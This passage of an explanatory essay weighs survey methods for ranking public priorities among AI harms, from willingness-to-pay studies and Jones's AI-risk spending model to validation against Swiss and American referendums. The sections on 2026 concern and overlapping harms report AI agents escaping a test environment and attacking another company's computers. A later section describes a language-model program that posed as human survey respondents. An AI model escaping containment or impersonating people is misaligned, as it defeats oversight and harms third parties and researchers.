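Kim and Shim (2024), in *A Study on Valuation of Intelligent CCTV Platforms Using Contingent Valuation Method*, asked South Koreans about software that picks out people and cars on security cameras and shows them to control-room staff. They estimated that the average household would pay 6,908 won a year, or about 150 billion won for the whole country. The study treats AI surveillance as a benefit, but the official's list counts it as a harm. In such a survey, people who would pay to have the software switched off can only refuse to pay for it. An official who wanted to know the public's view of surveillance would also have to ask what people would pay for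 less of it.

*Willingness to pay for insurance against mobile money fraud* used data from 4,266 adults in Ghana and found that about 24% would pay premiums. Insurance compensates the buyer after a fraud but doesn't prevent it or protect anyone else, so the figure is a poor guide to what people would pay for a public programme, even in Ghana.

### Calculating a price without a survey

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, put a price on AI risk without surveying anyone about AI, by using the value of a statistical life, which measures what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should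 Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that American agencies get their figures mainly from the extra wages paid in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use stated preferences.

Jones multiplied $10 million by 1% and concluded that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. This is more than annual US GDP per head, about $85,000. But a person would pay it to protect the rest of her life, perhaps another 40 years, so she could spread the cost over a decade or two.

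What a society should spend also depends on what the money can achieve. Jones built a model with these main assumptions:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of the next ten years.
- Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk.
- One year's entire GDP would remove half of the part that spending can eliminate.
- The remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 times a year's consumption.
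- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones changed the assumptions one at a time, the best level fell to 5.9% of GDP if spending could eliminate only a fifth of the risk, and rose to 29.5% if one future generation also counted. British GDP is about £3 trillion, so even 1% of it would be 300 times the official's £100 million.

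Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different combinations of assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs the best level was at least 1%, but in 33% it was zero. Jones gives a rough rule for when spending is worthwhile:

e × T × W > 1

Here *e* is the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, in years of income. In the main case, the average life ten years from now will be worth about 120 years of consumption, so a 1% risk of losing it is equivalent to losing 1.2 years. Money can remove only half of that risk, so *W* is 0.6. The rule gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is well worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1%, the result would be 0.3 and the best level of spending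 would be zero.

Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% chance of disaster justifies spending large sums, so people don't need to think it 90% likely before they act. This follows from the model if spending reduces the risk about as effectively as Jones assumes, but nobody has measured how effective it is.

Combining Jones's figure with survey results would also be a mistake. Suppose the official valued loss of control at $100,000 a person, from Jones, and fraud at £50 a household, from a referendum question. Loss of control would have a far higher value than fraud, but much of the difference could come from using a calculation for one harm and a survey for the other.

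Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, called Jones's paper admirably bold but questioned most parts of its calculation. Jones started from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a 0.3% risk of death. Lashkari replied that the pandemic's deaths and costs were clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less obvious what to spend the money on. The risks of climate change are more predictable, yet by Lashkari's figures the United States spends only about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting it.

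Lashkari also asked about catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few hands. The value of a statistical life can't be used to price these, and one of the official's five harms is of this kind. Many proposals for reducing the risk would also slow AI development, with the drawback of delaying its benefits. Since governments will learn more about the danger as AI develops, Lashkari suggested treating the decision as one that they revisit, whereas in Jones's model they make it once.

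### No agreed starting point

Researchers can take the starting figure for a survey about fraud from records, but they have to choose one for a catastrophe that has never happened. Jones used 1% for the next decade. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 10% for the next century and a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave 5%. They acknowledge that small changes in wording changed researchers' answers implausibly in an earlier survey. Lashkari notes that critics have attacked a later survey of 2,778 AI experts because its questions were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction.

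As in a choice experiment, some respondents won't believe the official's figure. Arrow and colleagues warned that people who reject a survey's facts are answering a different question. The official should ask respondents what they believe, and should also give different groups different starting figures to see how much the figure affects their answers.

A cost-benefit analyst can partly avoid this problem, because the value of a programme depends mainly on how much it reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley consider a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department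 of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted by 7% a year for a decade, they are worth $646 billion, still well above the cost.

The 0.1 points are a judgement, though, defended only as a low bar. AI safety also accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. The calculation supports spending on the whole set of measures but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the AI measures.

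### When the price exceeds people's income

People can't pay in proportion to the size of a risk once the sums become large. Someone who would pay £500 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would have to pay £50,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance, and may not have it. Jones's model allows for this by making each further cut in consumption reduce welfare more than the last. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated that a benevolent planner would give up 70% or more of consumption every year to remove an immediate 10% chance of extinction.

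No respondent would take a tax of that size seriously. Ruth might vote to pay £200 a year to prevent a 1% risk of extinction but only £250 to prevent a 10% risk, because she can't spare any more. That would look like insensitivity to scope, and the researcher would need to know her finances to tell the difference. Richer people also have more influence over the average, since they can offer thousands of pounds for safety that poorer people value just as much.

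### People who don't exist yet

The value of a statistical life concerns a person's own death. Lashkari asked whether human extinction is the same as the sum of every individual's death. Extinction would also end families, cultures and all future generations, and wages in dangerous jobs don't show how much people value those.

Shulman and Thornley reject the idea that governments should treat the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. Doing so could justify imposing extreme burdens on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They propose that governments instead count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. For illustration, if Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges that would help survivors rebuild after a catastrophe.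 Since there is no market for protecting future generations, contingent valuation would be an obvious way to find the real figure.

The amount people say they would pay would probably depend on how much the survey mentioned the future. Shulman and Thornley describe a study in which 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone but that humanity survives. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life is today. An official who added a similar prompt before the vote might get a much higher price.

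## Whether people have stable priorities among AI risks

If a few sentences about the long-term future can more than triple the share of people who judge extinction uniquely bad, many respondents may have had no settled view before the survey. A better question format can't solve this problem, because every format depends on people having priorities to report.

### Answers made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse raised the problem in 1964. In 1956, 1958 and 1960, researchers had asked the same Americans the same questions, including whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1956 answers would have resembled those from 1958 more than those from 1960, but they resembled both about equally. Converse concluded that a minority held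 firm views and most of the others answered more or less at random. He later called such answers non-attitudes.

Random answers can easily be mistaken for stable opinions when a survey is repeated. Suppose 20% of the official's respondents have a firm view on whether preventing job losses matters more than preventing fraud, and the other 80% choose between the two at random. If the official asks again a year later, everyone in the first group and half of the second will give the same answer as before. So 60% of the sample will look consistent, although only 20% have a view.

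Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions would produce much the same pattern, since even people with firm views may answer them differently on different days. When Achen allowed for this error, the views of Converse's respondents looked far more stable. Rewriting a vague question can help the official only if people have a view to report.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found another kind of instability. In experiments published in 1971, people often chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over a bet with a low chance of a large one, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino later did the same with their own money. Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the question affects what they consider. Asking people to price a bet draws their attention to the size of the prize, while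 asking them to choose between bets draws more attention to the chance of winning.

Loss of control is a little like the long shot, since it may be unlikely but the stakes are enormous. Ruth might choose a programme to prevent fraud over one to prevent loss of control, then offer to pay more for the one she rejected. If she constructed both answers on the spot, neither is her "real" preference.

### Stable values and changing beliefs

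One reply is that people's values can be stable even when their answers aren't. In 1991, Baruch Fischhoff, another psychologist, described the possibility that people have some basic values and have to work out what these imply for unfamiliar questions. Ruth may always have believed that it is worse to harm people who had no say in a risk. But her answer about loss of control also depends on how likely she thinks it is, and she may have little idea.

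Estimates of that kind vary widely. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) describes an earlier American survey about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Ruth could read an article and raise her estimate from 1% to 15% without any change in what she cares about.

People's reasons for dismissing AI risk are often beliefs about facts too. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 31% who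 disagreed:

- 36% said other priorities mattered more, often climate change.
- 23% said AI would not cause extinction.
- 22% said AI was not a threat yet.
- 9% said humans would keep AI under control.

The last three reasons are claims about the world. One person doubted the danger because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take dictation, and might answer differently after using a system from 2026. Even the first reason was often partly factual, since many people said that other threats would arrive sooner. Only about 11% of the whole sample (36% of 31%) gave that reason. Some of these people may have objected only to the comparison with nuclear war, and might still support spending money on AI risk.

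Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,774 British adults, makes a stronger claim for stability. It says the public has already formed strong views on AI, and that these are broadly consistent across demographic groups. But someone can firmly favour regulation without knowing which harm regulators should tackle first. Daniel Stone, the organisation's executive director, expects attitudes to shift and describes the findings in *UK AI Compass* as a snapshot.

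The official could test whether values are stable by asking everyone to assume the same chances and effects, recording what they personally believe, and repeating the survey months later. If people's beliefs changed but their exchange rates didn't, the reply would be right. Nobody seems to have done this for AI harms. The closest evidence is a six-month study by Vo and colleagues, which found stable priorities but analysed only people who said their attitudes to AI hadn't changed.

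### Prompted and unprompted concern

In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. From the responses, Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. A year earlier, the polling company YouGov had asked people to pick up to three threats from a list, and about 17% had picked AI.

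The prompt probably made more difference than these figures suggest. Most of Elsey and Moss's respondents named three threats, while YouGov's picked about two on average, which helps explain why climate change scored 58% in Elsey and Moss's survey but only 38% in YouGov's. AI did better on YouGov's list even though people made fewer choices. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI unprompted but find the danger plausible when they see it listed, or that they may think of it but not name it for fear of looking silly.

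Questions about AI alone produce much higher figures. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and respondents could say so without leaving out nuclear war. Wiblin (2026) observes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities want companies to develop AI more carefully but don't yet consider the issue extremely important.

The official will have to list the harms anyway, so prompted answers are closer to what the budget requires. An unprompted question at the start would still be useful for identifying people who had thought of a harm before seeing it listed. If their exchange rates differed greatly from everyone else's, the average could change as more people learned about the harm.

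People may also miss harms they can't see. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot, based on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as developers collecting or using data in harmful ways.

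People also raised a wide range of worries in response to the scenarios, whereas earlier research had suggested that many people knew of only a few risks to society. Ruth, who gave surveillance 5 points out of 100, might give it more after reading how an AI company had gathered people's data. The official would then have to decide whether the scenario had informed her or just pushed her toward a higher number.

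### What moves people to act

Campaigners test which descriptions of AI risk persuade people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation had each person answer 15 best-worst questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. Each of the six themes had only three messages, so a theme's score could depend heavily on one of them. Mental health did badly largely because people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, Trippenbach and colleagues report, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked its other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

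Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments with 3,467 British adults. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the organisation's own account of the trial, reports that AI's environmental impact was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job loss ranked much lower, although it is the harm people mention most often unprompted, and extinction again came last. Anger was more closely associated with action than fear was. An independent replication would be valuable because the article encourages funders to support campaigns against data centres, and the organisation's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its donors.

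Using either ranking to divide the £100 million would be a mistake, because whether Ruth acts depends partly on whether she thinks it would achieve anything. She might sign a petition against a data centre near her home because the council can refuse permission, and still want most of the money spent on preventing loss of control, where she can't see what her signature would change. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. People may most want the government to deal with the harms they feel unable to fight themselves.

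The same message can also affect people's actions and attitudes differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested several strategies an AI system could use to persuade people to sign real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament. Each strategy raised the share who signed by 16 to 24 percentage points. The effects on support for the petitions varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standardised units, and some were not significant.

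These tests do give the official a reason to be careful with wording. The most compelling story tested in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* was about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, even though that story was invented and the others came from news reports. If a survey illustrates fraud with a pensioner who lost her savings but gives only a percentage for biological attacks, people may rank fraud first because of the pensioner.

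Worrying more about one AI harm doesn't necessarily make people worry less about another. Neuroscience News describes a University of Zurich study in which learning about future threats from AI did not reduce people's concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. With a fixed budget, though, spending more on one harm leaves less for the others, even if concern about all of them has risen.

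### How concern changed in 2026

Americans heard a lot of alarming news about AI in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents broke out of a test environment that summer and attacked another company's computers. A researcher left Anthropic, another leading AI company, over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

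The September poll found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. This difference could be due to chance, although Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) presents it as growing wariness. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change is about 4 points.

Views shifted more clearly over three years, but only in part of the public. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Both groups lived through the same events, so events alone don't explain the change. They may have followed different coverage, or come to associate AI with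 politicians they like or dislike.

The gap also appears in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But in the AP-NORC poll from the same month, similar shares of both parties said it was important to keep AI under human control. Whether an official sees the public as divided or united could depend on which question the survey asked.

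Polls like these show changes in concern, but they don't measure changes in the trade-offs people would make between risks. The official could track those trade-offs by asking new samples the same choice questions every few months. Until then, it would be premature to move millions of pounds after a single month of bad headlines, especially since a programme may take years to have an effect.

### Harms that overlap

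The official's five harms can cause or include one another. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test and hacked another company, the incident was both a loss of control and a cyberattack. Campaigners deliberately connect such harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a story that appealed to conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups. The story began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moved to the escaped agents and ended with a future catastrophe.

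People who worry about one of these harms tend to worry about the others. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked 1,800 British people how far they agreed that AI was likely to cause widespread unemployment, that people risked losing control over their lives, that military AI could escalate conflicts and that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. The answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81, which for four questions implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between any two. Some of that correlation may come from people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given, since all four statements presented AI as a risk. But some of it may reflect a general unease about AI rather than separate worries about each harm.

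When risks overlap, an official who uses people's weights counts the same concern twice. Suppose Ruth gives loss of control 40 points and job loss 20. Of the 20, 12 are for the hardship of being out of work. The other eight are for her fear that companies without human staff would have nobody left who could overrule their AI systems, which is a fear about loss of control. Redundancy payments would then seem to address a harm worth 20 points, though they would do nothing about the part worth eight.

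The boundaries between categories can also decide which risk comes first. In Elsey and Moss's survey, climate change led with 58%, ahead of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%. When they combined these weapons with other kinds of war, the total was 75%, ahead of 65% for climate change and other environmental problems together. (In a budget task, partition dependence adds to this effect.)

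The official could avoid much of the overlap by asking people to weigh final outcomes, such as deaths, lost income and lost privacy, and having analysts estimate how much each programme would change them. But people also care how a harm comes about. Friedman's respondents prioritised risks that seemed unfair to their victims, and a list of outcomes would not show whether someone died in an accident or in an attack.

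### Refusing to trade

Some people won't trade at all. In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to give up in exchange for anything else. Suppose Omar believes that no benefit could justify AI surveillance of public places. None of the five methods lets him say so, and the official could misread his answer to each of them:

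| Method | What Omar might do | How the official might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Likert importance scale | Rates reducing surveillance "extremely important" | He feels the same as everyone else who chose that label |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks surveillance as most important in every list | He puts it first but would trade it for enough of something else |
| Discrete choice experiment | Always chooses the programme with the least surveillance | He has an enormous but finite exchange rate |
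| Budget allocation | Gives surveillance almost nothing, because a ban would be cheap | He hardly cares about it |
| Contingent valuation | Votes no, because people shouldn't have to pay for a right | Less surveillance is worth less to him than the price |

Omar's refusal could therefore count heavily in a choice experiment but for nothing in a willingness-to-pay survey, where the researcher might also discard his vote as a protest.

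Such refusals may be less absolute than they sound. Baron and Leshner found in 2000 that people often backed down when asked about cases where a small or unlikely violation would prevent a much greater harm. Omar might accept a day of AI surveillance at one railway station to find a kidnapped child. If so, he does have an exchange rate, though a survey with ordinary amounts might not detect it. If he still refuses, the official should report how many people share his view instead of averaging it with everyone else's. They may be demanding a legal limit on what the government can do, which no amount of spending to reduce other harms would satisfy.

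### Who answers

Many of these studies use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys for money. Elsey and Moss used one called Prolific, as did Li and colleagues. Elsey and Moss weighted the answers so that their sample matched British adults on age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. But weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. For example, people who earn money from small online tasks may use AI more than others of the same age and education, and may have more reason to fear that it will take their work.

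Some panel members also make implausible claims about themselves. In an opt-in survey by the Pew Research Center, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Panels that recruit from randomly selected addresses avoid some of these problems. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* used one such panel, run by the polling company Ipsos, to survey 3,727 British adults in 2025. These panels can also give tablets to people who aren't online, whom an internet survey would otherwise miss. People who rarely use the internet may care less about chatbots, but AI can still affect their jobs or benefits.

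Surveys need extra respondents from small groups to measure their views accurately. If a group makes up 4% of the population, a sample of 1,000 will include about 40 of its members, and percentages for the group will have a margin of error of about 15 points. Interviewing 400 members reduces the margin to about 5 points, and the researcher can then weight them back to 4% in the national figure. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* describes a survey that deliberately included extra people from low-income and minority ethnic backgrounds. Extra respondents matter for the official's list because a national average could hide strong opposition to surveillance in the neighbourhoods where police use it most.

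### Answers written by machines

Some survey responses may come from AI programs. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that used a language model to complete online surveys while posing as a person with a particular age, income and political outlook. It passed 99.8% of attention checks. Westwood calculated that adding between 10 and 52 such responses, at about five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election. Those polls were very close, so overturning a clearer result would take more fake responses. The experiment showed that such fraud is possible but did not measure how common it is.

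Human respondents also use language models. About a third of the online panel members surveyed by Zhang, Xu and Alvero said they had used one to help answer open-ended survey questions. This is a particular problem when a survey asks people to name dangers unprompted, because the answers could come from a chatbot instead. It also makes people's written explanations of a budget less useful for checking what they meant.

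The usual attention checks could increase the share of survey responses that come from machines. Suppose the official's survey gets 1,000 responses, 50 of them from machines. If the checks remove 300 careless humans and no machines, the machines' share rises from 5% to about 7%. If 30% of the remaining humans and all 50 machines put loss of control first, the reported figure will be 35%. The machines might also give the same answers six months later, which would make the public's priorities look more stable than they are. The official could interview part of the sample in person and check whether they give about the same exchange rates as those who answer online.

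## Whether the methods agree with one another and with behaviour

Even if every respondent is human, attentive and settled in their views, two methods can produce different results. People might treat job loss as nearly as important as attacks when they divide points, but less than half as important when they choose between programmes. To decide which result to trust, the official can look at studies that measure the same preferences in several ways or compare survey answers with what people did when the result was binding.

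### Asking about importance and inferring it

Louviere and Islam (2008), in *A comparison of importance weights and willingness-to-pay measures*, compared four ways of measuring how much people care about a product's features. For the two direct measures, respondents either picked the most and least important features or divided a fixed number of points among all the features. The two indirect measures were importance weights and willingness to pay, both calculated from choice experiments. The direct measures agreed closely with each other, as did the indirect ones, but direct and indirect measures agreed less.

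The close agreement within each pair is not very surprising. Both direct methods show people only a feature's name, so they share any misunderstandings the name causes, and both indirect measures start from choices. Louviere and Islam used choice experiments as the standard because earlier research had found that such experiments predict real choices. Even so, direct and indirect measures can differ without either being wrong.

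Ruth, for example, gave attacks 25 points and job loss 20, or 80% as many. Suppose her choices between programmes fit the coefficients in the earlier choice experiment. V differed between the best and worst levels by 0.6 for jobs and 1.5 for attacks, so job loss appears to matter only 40% as much. If the survey had varied job losses by 120,000 instead of 60,000, the difference for jobs would have been 1.2 and the two methods would have agreed. Ruth may have been imagining about 120,000 job losses when she divided her points.

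People can also sincerely say that something is important even though it seldom affects their choices. Airline passengers, for example, may say that safety matters most but choose flights by price because they think all the airlines are safe enough.

A fairer comparison would use the same amounts in both methods. The official could put "1,000 fewer job losses" and "40,000 fewer frauds" in a best-worst list for one group, and offer another group programmes that differ by those amounts. If the two groups still put different improvements first, the official would have reason to suspect at least one of the methods.

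Economists have made many more comparisons for willingness to pay. Zawojska and Czajkowski (2015), in *Re-examining empirical evidence on contingent valuation*, describe a review by Richard Carson and colleagues of 616 comparisons from 83 studies. Each comparison was between a survey value and one inferred from behaviour, such as how much people spent travelling to a forest. On average, the survey values were 89% of the behavioural ones. Reviews of particular goods, such as wetlands and coral reefs, have found survey values too high in some cases and too low in others. These comparisons also leave out what people would pay for the sake of others.

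### Ratings against forced choices

Forced choices tend to separate items more clearly than ratings do. In the seven-country experiment, a safety purpose substantially affected people's choices but hardly changed their ratings. The clearer separation could still be an illusion, because a forced choice makes people pick one item even when they value both equally.

Researchers therefore also test how well each method predicts other outcomes. Chrzan and Golovashkina's *An empirical test of six stated importance measures* compared ratings, best-worst scaling, points and three other methods in a customer satisfaction survey of 1,284 people. Some methods clearly outperformed others on speed, how well they separated the items, and predictive validity. Market researchers generally find that best-worst scaling separates items better than ratings do. In health research, Mühlbacher and colleagues go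 further, arguing on theoretical grounds that ratings cannot predict choices because they rely on the assumption that people can report value on a numerical scale.

That argument is too strong, at least for politics. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) asked 3,551 American adults in October 2018 about ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and equal pay. They randomly assigned each person to one of three methods. One group said how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy. Another did the same and also rated how important each issue was to them personally. The third used quadratic voting, with 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies.

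Respondents then had a chance to act on their opinions. They were all entered in a lottery with 40 prizes of $100, and could promise part of any winnings to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, the researchers invited some of them to write to senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

Ratings predicted behaviour, but quadratic votes predicted it better. People who rated themselves strongly in favour of gun control, for instance, gave more to the cause than people who favoured it mildly. But the difference in gun-related donations between the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents was 0.59 standard deviations larger with quadratic voting than with simple ratings. In the tasks four months later, the estimated relationship with behaviour was at least twice as large for quadratic votes as for simple ratings. Adding the question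 about personal importance to the simple ratings increased the relationship by half at most, and none of those increases was statistically significant. The later samples were too small to establish that quadratic voting predicted behaviour better than the two ratings combined.

The comparison may favour quadratic voting because it measures how differently people at the two ends of a scale behave. Many people choose the strongest label, but few cast seven votes on one issue, so the ends of the quadratic scale contain only the most committed people. Cavaillé and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it separates people who care about an issue from those who choose the strongest label out of party loyalty. Most men and women said they "strongly favour" equal pay, but the more votes people cast for it, the more likely they were to be women. The researchers acknowledge, however, that noise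 increased along with the useful information. Quadratic voting also had a higher dropout rate, at 6% compared with 1% for the other methods.

Most of these tests compare people, whereas the official needs to compare harms. The tests suggest that someone who casts five votes for gun control cares more about it than someone who casts two, but they don't show that a person who casts four votes on guns and two on immigration cares twice as much about guns.

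One task came closer to a trade-off. Respondents decided how much money to give a stranger, then learned that the stranger had donated to one group that supported immigration and another that opposed gun control. They could then raise or cut the gift, so someone who favoured both immigration and gun control had to decide which donation mattered more. The gap between a person's votes on the two issues better predicted whether they cut the gift than the gap between their ratings did, though the estimates were imprecise.

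### Survey choices and Swiss votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on whether individual immigrants could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including age, sex, education and country of origin. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used these ballots to test choice experiments in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities, asked them to judge invented applicants described by the same kinds of details, and compared their answers with the old votes.

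Country of origin had by far the largest effect in the real ballots. Voters were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The most accurate survey design showed two applicants side by side in a table and let people accept or reject each one. Its estimates for 21 features differed from the real effects by 2 points on average and 9 at most. It also closely matched the effect of origin, which is better evidence of its accuracy than the small average error, because many of the real effects were close to zero.

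Other designs did worse. The one most like the leaflets, a paragraph about a single applicant, almost entirely missed the effect of origin. In that version, 72% of people accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% when applicants appeared side by side, which suggests that many weren't paying much attention. A third version made people choose one applicant from each pair, as many experiments on AI do. It overestimated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points.

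The sample mattered even more than the design. When Hainmueller and colleagues gave the forced-choice version to students and staff at a university in Zurich, the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared. An official who surveyed an unrepresentative group could get equally misleading priorities even from a good questionnaire.

Even the best design predicted that voters would reject only 21% of the applicants, when they had rejected 37%. Choice experiments may therefore be better at estimating the relative effects of features than at predicting overall support. This is encouraging for exchange rates, which depend on relative effects, but small errors can still matter. In the earlier example, 60,000 more job losses reduced support for a programme by 12 points, and the exchange rate was about 53,000 jobs per percentage point of attack risk. If the true effect of the job losses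 were 10 points, the rate would be 64,000. If it were 3 points, the rate would exceed 210,000. That would be an error of 9 points in the estimated effect, as large as the worst error in the best Swiss design.

A survey can also predict votes that the official shouldn't follow. This one succeeded largely by reproducing discrimination by origin, which the Swiss constitution prohibits. Similarly, an accurate survey might show that most people would vote to protect only their own neighbourhoods from AI surveillance, but that wouldn't justify the preference.

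### Surveys before a referendum

Zawojska and Czajkowski list seven studies that compared valuation surveys with real referendums, and six found no significant difference. Some of these results depend on how researchers treat undecided respondents. For example, *Externally validating contingent valuation* (Vossler, Kerkvliet and colleagues, 2003) found that a survey in Corvallis, Oregon, closely matched a vote on money for open space only if "undecided" counted as "no". Respondents may also have known about an upcoming referendum and already made up their minds, which would make a survey look more accurate than it is.

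Only two of the seven studies avoided this problem and gave respondents reason to think their answers mattered. *Is hypothetical bias universal?* (Johnston, 2006) used a survey that determined whether a referendum would take place. The proposal and the information about it were the same in the survey and the referendum, and the results did not differ significantly.

The other study concerned a property tax increase in Middleborough, Massachusetts, to pay for open space, recreation and water protection. Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, surveyed registered voters before the referendum in November 2010, when most of them hadn't heard about it. In *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, a presentation of the same research, they report these results:

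| Group | Number of people | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Voters in the referendum | 8,166 | 53.5% |
| All survey respondents | 478 | 50.7% |
| Respondents who thought the survey might influence policy | 370 | 57.4% |
| Respondents who thought it would have no influence | 91 | 25.6% |

In three of the town's six precincts, support was significantly lower in the survey than in the referendum. These differences disappeared when the researchers left out people who thought the survey would have no influence, so they concluded that surveys match votes if respondents believe their answers count. But for the town as a whole, the full sample was slightly closer to the referendum result than the sample without those people. They may also distrust the council with their taxes, and they voted in the referendum, as did everyone else in the sample. The official should ask whether respondents expect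 the survey to matter, but report the results with and without those who don't.

How much influence a survey needs to have is unclear. Zawojska and Czajkowski describe an experiment by Cummings and Taylor in which people voted as they would in a binding referendum only if the chance that the result would be binding was above 50%. In an experiment by Carson, Groves and List, people voted much the same way whether that chance was 20%, 50% or 80%.

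The exception among the seven studies is *Contingent valuation and real referendum behaviour*, by Schläpfer, Roschewitz and Hanley, which used a 1996 survey of what people in the Swiss canton of Zurich would pay to protect the local landscape. A few months after the survey, the canton voted on increasing its fund for nature and heritage. In 2001, 28 respondents recalled voting no. The increase would have cost them an average of about 10 francs a year each, yet in the survey they had offered an average of 330 francs for landscape protection. The programmes differed, since the fund also paid for historic buildings, and respondents may have misremembered how they voted five years earlier. These problems could explain some of the no votes, but they hardly seem enough to explain a gap of 320 francs.

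The size of the error may also vary by country. Ehmke, Lusk and List, in *Is Hypothetical Bias a Universal Phenomenon?*, compared real and hypothetical votes in China, France, Niger and two American states. The gap between them differed significantly by place, and people in Niger understated what they would pay. If people in one country said they would pay more to reduce AI fraud than people in another, some of the difference could come from this bias.

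Zawojska and Czajkowski argue that surveys reveal true preferences when people cast a single yes-or-no vote, would have to pay if the programme went ahead and believe that their answers matter. The evidence is encouraging, though few studies meet these conditions, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. The format it supports, a single vote on one package at one price, is also the least useful for comparing harms. In theory, the repeated questions in a choice experiment give people reasons to answer strategically, and as of 2015 nobody had measured how much bias this causes.

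### What could serve as a check for AI

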